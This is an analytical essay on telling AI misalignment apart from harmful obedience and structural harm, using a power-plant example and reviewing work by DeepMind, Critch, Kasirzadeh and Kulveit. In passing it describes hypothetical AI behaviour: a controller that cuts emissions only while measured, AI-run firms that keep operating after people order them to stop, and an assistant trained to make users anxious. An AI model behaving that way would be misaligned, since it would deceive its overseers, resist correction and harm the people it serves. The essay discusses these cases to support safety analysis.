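An AI system could run for decades without an accident while the people around it steadily lost clean air, water, land or influence. A good safety analysis would list those losses, but they wouldn't show by themselves that the system was misaligned. The table gives three verdicts that could fit the same record, in which smoke from the ten power plants kills 20 people a year.

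| Verdict | What happens at the plants | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | A controller burns dirty fuel although its operator wants low emissions | The developer, by correcting the controller |
| Harmful obedience | The operator wants cheap electricity and accepts the smoke, and the controller does as it asks | The operator, or a regulator that restrains it |
| Structural harm | Every operator would prefer a cleaner plant, but competition punishes any that cleans up alone | Somebody who can change the rules for all ten |

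To call an AI system misaligned, an analyst has to specify whose wishes count. A controller with the wrong goal is misaligned with its own operator, while one that obeys its operator may be misaligned only with the residents. When the harm is structural, the operators dislike the result too, but making one controller more obedient wouldn't change it.

### Evidence that separates the verdicts

An investigator could start by ordering a controller to burn cleaner fuel whatever the cost. If emissions stay the same, or fall only while somebody is measuring them, the controller is pursuing something its operator didn't ask for. A controller that complies may still have had the wrong goal, because the operator may have told it to cut costs without realising that it would switch fuels. The investigator therefore has to find out what the operator knew. Minutes showing that managers read the emissions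 figures and kept the cheaper fuel would point to harmful obedience.

To test for structural harm, the investigator asks what would happen if only one operator behaved better. Suppose the filter that removes 90% of emissions costs $5 million a year, and each plant makes a profit of $4 million. If only one operator fits the filter, it loses $1 million a year and eventually closes its plant. The other nine plants burn more fuel to replace the lost electricity, and the smoke still kills 20 people a year. If a regulator makes all ten fit the filter, they can all raise their prices and stay open, and deaths fall to 2 a year even though the controllers haven't changed.

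Company accounts can show whether competition prevents an operator from installing the filter. An operator with a profit of $50 million could pay for the filter and stay in business, so competition is not its real reason for going without one.

Correcting an AI system's wrong goal can make it more likely to obey harmful orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that people could catastrophically misuse even an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk, though they think better techniques are possible in principle. Similarly, a perfectly obedient controller would obey an order to turn off the filter whenever the inspectors went home.

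### Google DeepMind's line between misalignment and structural risk

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AGI. They group risks by the kind of remedy each needs:

- Misuse: a user tells the system to do harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly does harm that the developer didn't intend.
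- Mistakes: the system does harm through a short sequence of outputs, without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: many people, organisations or AI systems interact to cause harm that nobody could have prevented by changing just one of them.

They interpret "knowingly" broadly, so it includes a harmful habit that a model picked up in training.

Slow harm from one system can fit none of these groups. If a plant's AI system obeys an instruction to burn dirty fuel, and the developer doesn't object to dirty fuel, the resulting harm is neither misuse nor misalignment. If a controller burned dirty fuel for years with no information about its effects on health, the harm wouldn't be a "mistake" either, because years of fuel choices are not a short sequence. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their groups overlap and don't cover everything.

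Their definition of structural risk is also unclear about how much of the harm a single change has to prevent. A filter at one plant would prevent 1.8 of the 20 deaths, so the smoke is a structural risk if a single change has to prevent all the harm, but not if preventing part of it is enough.

The paper leaves structural risks out of its plan because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a developer can't create alone. *Risk Areas*, a web summary of the paper, gives examples such as AI companions that distort real relationships and a gradual loss of human control over political and economic decisions. Alignment research could still help with these risks, because regulators can require a model to meet a loosely worded standard only if developers know how to train the model to meet it.

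### Critch's production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. It goes as follows:

1. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff, and it takes over most of their work.
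2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.
3. Automated firms in construction, property, materials and utilities begin trading with each other. With robot factories, they can keep producing without anything from outside firms. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years, most of its human workers have left with generous payments.
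4. The firms stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Because goods are so cheap, nobody can persuade a court that consumers are worse off.
5. Company directors can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms are a danger, people depend on them and can't shut them down.
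6. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out. People need them to survive, but the machines don't.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too and regulators demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow richer. A faster version takes a year or two. All the versions end the same way, because companies are always under pressure to produce more.

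Critch calls this pressure a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter which companies carry out each step. Similarly, a group walking to a restaurant keeps going if one person wanders off, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that the idea directs attention to the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, regulation or unions, rather than to particular firms.

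This suggests two kinds of remedy. Developers could give every system a strong aversion to sidelining people, and governments could reduce the competition or help firms cooperate. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

A sceptic can object that these firms have the wrong goal. Their shareholders need oxygen too, so a system that served them would work as hard to secure oxygen as electricity. The story supports this reading, since it describes the firms' true objectives as opaque products of training. A defender could answer that each board tells its system to stop asking for approval because the meetings slow the company down. Every board would like all the companies to slow down, but the boards can't agree to do it.

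That answer works only if looking after people is expensive. Suppose two firms earn the same return, and one reinvests all its profits while the other spends 5% of its profits on protecting farmland and water and reinvests the rest. When the first has grown 100-fold, the second has grown about 79-fold (100^0.95) and is still a serious competitor. If the protection took half its profits, it would have grown only 10-fold. Critch doesn't estimate the cost, so the story doesn't show that competition would drive out firms that protect people.

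At first, boards give up control to keep pace with their rivals, and the harm is structural. Later, people order the firms to stop and the firms carry on, which means that at least some of the AI systems have the wrong goal.

### Sorting risks by who is accountable

Critch later worked with the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a wider classification. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms to society by whose actions lead to them, whether those people act together, and whether they intend the harm. This gives six types of risk, and the table combines the two that involve weapons.

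| Type | Who is accountable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Nobody in particular | The production web |
| Bigger than expected | A developer who misjudged a system's reach | A chatbot advises whole groups of friends to get away from stress, and they leave their jobs together |
| Worse than expected | A developer who meant well | An email assistant gradually teaches its users to distrust each other |
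| Wilful indifference | A company that doesn't care about the harm | A company wins users by causing problems that only its product can solve |
| Criminal or state weaponisation | People who intend harm | Somebody converts a delivery drone to carry explosives |

The classification is meant to cover every case, like an engineer's fault tree. Its designers admit that this doesn't make it useful, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

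The email assistant shows how gradual harm can be evidence of misalignment. It suggests replies and explains them, and the developer trains it on how often people send what it suggests. Users send more of its suggestions when it has made them nervous about offending someone, so it learns to make them nervous. The change takes years to become obvious. Nobody wanted this result, and rival companies didn't force it on anyone. The developer can remedy this by measuring how users feel as well as how often they use the product.

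Critch and Russell also argue that a system's best behaviour depends on how many copies of it are running. A chatbot that suggests lunch in Central Park to one person gives that person a pleasant walk, but a million copies giving the same advice would overcrowd the park. They want developers to make systems account for the number of copies. At the power plants, a controller could consider emissions from all ten plants before choosing a fuel, instead of treating its own share as negligible.

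### Accumulative risk

Discussions of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, have usually focused on sudden catastrophes. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event and excludes combinations of events that are merely "bad in sum". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions from AI weaken society until one more shock causes permanent collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

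Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. This view is attractive partly because it connects researchers who worry about extinction with those who worry about present harms such as surveillance and discrimination, two groups that often disagree.

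A collapse of this kind wouldn't show that any particular AI system had the wrong goal. The propaganda and surveillance tools in the story mostly do what their users want, and the job losses come from many employers' separate decisions.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also ends with a triggering event, whereas the smoke kills people at a steady rate whether or not society ever collapses. Accumulative risk is closer to the threshold cases, in which an analyst needs to know how far the total is from the dangerous level. Kasirzadeh leaves that question for other work, so her account explains how a collapse could happen but not how close one is.

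### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if every AI system followed its instructions. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people some of what they want. This is partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it is largely because these institutions need human work and thought to run. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

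In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. Companies make what people will buy with their wages. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere and companies would have less reason to make things for people. Governments that raised most of their taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep citizens educated, healthy and content. Police and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which limits what a government dares to do, but automated forces might not.

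The ten plants show this on a small scale. If the hundred people who staff them threatened to walk out over the smoke, the operators would have to listen, unless the AI controllers could run the plants alone. The operators could then ignore the staff without any change in the controllers' goals.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, energy or land because AI-run businesses outbid them. Obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

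The best historical evidence for the argument comes from "rentier states", which get their revenue from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the effect isn't automatic. No state has yet stopped needing its people altogether, so the argument about what would happen then goes well beyond the evidence.

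To list "people lose influence" as a loss, an analyst would need a way to measure it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to AI, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how complicated laws become. The last is a weak indicator, since laws were often impossible to understand long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that we have no outside standard for measuring many institutions.

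### The dispute over "accident" and "misuse"

Writers on AI risk often divide it into accidents and misuse. David Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, criticized this division in a 2023 blog post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. In his view, "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and "misuse" suggests that someone malicious intended it. He expects the real cause to be people who accept some danger to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

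Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people often get blamed for accidents. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had the word "accident" in its title and still found plenty of fault. Byrnes also wanted a way to tell newcomers that an AI might kill everyone even if the people who switched it on didn't want that, because newcomers tend to assume that somebody must have ordered it.

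Rob Bensinger defended the distinction as one between harm that developers intend and harm that they don't. If someone tried to use AI to become a dictator but lost control of it, Bensinger would group this with accidents, because what the person wanted made no difference to the outcome. He also thought a word like "recklessness" could backfire, since researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that it didn't apply to them.

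Krueger asked whether "intend" meant seeking an outcome or merely being able to predict it. The operators in the smoke example don't want anyone to die, but they can predict that about 20 people will. If intending requires wanting, Bensinger's distinction counts those deaths as accidents. Krueger replied to Byrnes that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and Leveson's definition of an accident as unplanned also excludes the smoke.

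Byrnes came to agree that the two words don't cover every case. His example was a war in which two countries each tell an AI system to win, and the fighting kills everyone. Both systems do what their generals asked, and neither side has to be malicious. Krueger clarified that he objected mainly to treating the two words as covering everything between them.

The word "structural" has a disadvantage too. Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, commented that it can suggest nobody in particular did wrong, whereas people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. Shah's point is a reason to check the operators' claims that competition left them no choice.

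### Would people notice and stop it?

People have noticed and corrected slow harm before. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1974 scientists proposed that CFCs might be destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, and the treaty took effect in 1989. Food regulators also limit lead, although nobody could detect the effect of the lead in one meal.

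The production web would be much easier to notice than lead, since people would be running out of water. Governments have regulated companies and even gone to war over much smaller harms. If AI systems were honest with their users, political leaders could also ask them where the economy was heading and get a warning in time to act.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing the harm may not be enough to stop it. As AI companies grow richer, they can spend more on influencing politicians and public opinion, which helps them grow richer still. Critch and Russell point to the oil and tobacco industries, which people built and then found very hard to regulate.

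Some gradual harms are easier to correct than others. Smoke doesn't make a regulator less able to order filters, and damage to the ozone layer didn't stop governments from signing a treaty. But people who lose influence have less of what they need to get it back. An analyst should therefore ask who could stop a gradual harm and whether the harm weakens them. If it does, waiting for clear proof is much riskier.

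### The missing social mechanism

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for treating society as passive. Jedlička credits them with bringing economics, politics and culture into the subject. But in their scenarios technology advances, institutions weaken, and every feedback loop makes things worse. Jedlička finds no loop in which people see what is happening, object, and change its course.

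He lists several social processes that could do this. People act on their beliefs about a technology, and even false beliefs can have large effects, as when rumours cause a run on a healthy bank. People also organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Early decisions can fix a technology's path for a long time, as Britain's choice of a standard railway gauge did in 1846. Countries also differ, so the European Union's stronger protection for workers might absorb shocks that would cause turmoil in the United States.

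Jedlička expects serious conflict, perhaps between "AI-loyalists" whose income depends on AI and people who have lost their jobs to it. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt society before such AI arrives, and calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity".

The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance. They argue that automated surveillance could stop protests early, and that countries that held back from AI might end up weaker than those that didn't. Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Some of his mechanisms could speed up the decline, since a powerful group of loyalists would defend the system and early decisions could make it harder to reverse.

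Jedlička is right that the scenarios don't explain why resistance would fail everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that is both global and permanent, which is the least supported part of their argument. If countries lose influence over AI at different speeds, people in one can learn from what happens in another. But Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong resistance would be either, so his paper makes the future look less certain without showing that it's safer.

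### Which parts rest on evidence

Some steps in these arguments have already happened, while others exist only in stories.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Automated systems from different companies can together cause harm that none of the companies wanted | Evidence: in the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms helped wipe about $1 trillion off American shares in under half an hour |
| An industry can obstruct the people trying to regulate it | Evidence: oil and tobacco companies |
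| Governments that depend less on their citizens listen to them less | Some evidence from oil states, with exceptions |
| A group of firms can supply all its own needs without people | Scenario |
| Small disruptions from AI can push society past a point of no return | Scenario, with no estimate of where that point is |
| Machines use up what people need before anyone can stop them | Scenario |

Chin treats the flash crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because traders had been handing trading over to algorithms for years before the crash. It is a weak precedent for the later steps of such a loss, because prices rebounded almost at once, nobody died, and people remained in charge of the market.

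The scenarios can still help an analyst decide what to measure. But a controller's developer shouldn't have to answer for how the production web scenario ends merely because its first step, automation that saves money, has happened.

### Something definite to fix

Kulveit and colleagues use "misaligned" for economies, cultures and states as well as for AI systems. A critic can object that if every bad outcome counts as misalignment, the word no longer helps a developer decide what to do. An engineer who hears that a controller ignored an order can look for the fault, but hearing only that 20 people a year are dying gives them no fault to look for, because the controller may be working exactly as instructed. Such a broad word would also be a poor warning about systems that do ignore orders.

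Shah and colleagues avoid this by measuring misalignment against the developer's intent. But this definition leaves out the people a system harms. If a developer built a controller to burn the cheapest fuel regardless of who breathed the smoke, the controller would count as aligned. People living nearby could reasonably object that it is wrong for them, even if it suits everyone who paid for it.

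A developer can also sometimes fix structural harm. If all ten controllers run on one model, changing that model to cut emissions would give no operator an advantage over the others. But if the operators could switch to another company's model that still chose the cheaper fuel, the developers would face the same competitive pressure as the operators, and a regulator would have to set a rule for both.

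An analyst can keep the broad meaning of misalignment and still make the finding useful by naming whose wishes the system goes against and which change would reduce the harm. In the running example as first described, nothing suggests that a controller has disobeyed anyone, and each operator could prevent 1.8 deaths a year by fitting a filter. Unless the accounts show that the filter would put a plant out of business, the case counts as harmful obedience. The controllers are aligned with the operators but misaligned with the residents, and retraining them to follow orders more closely wouldn't prevent any deaths.
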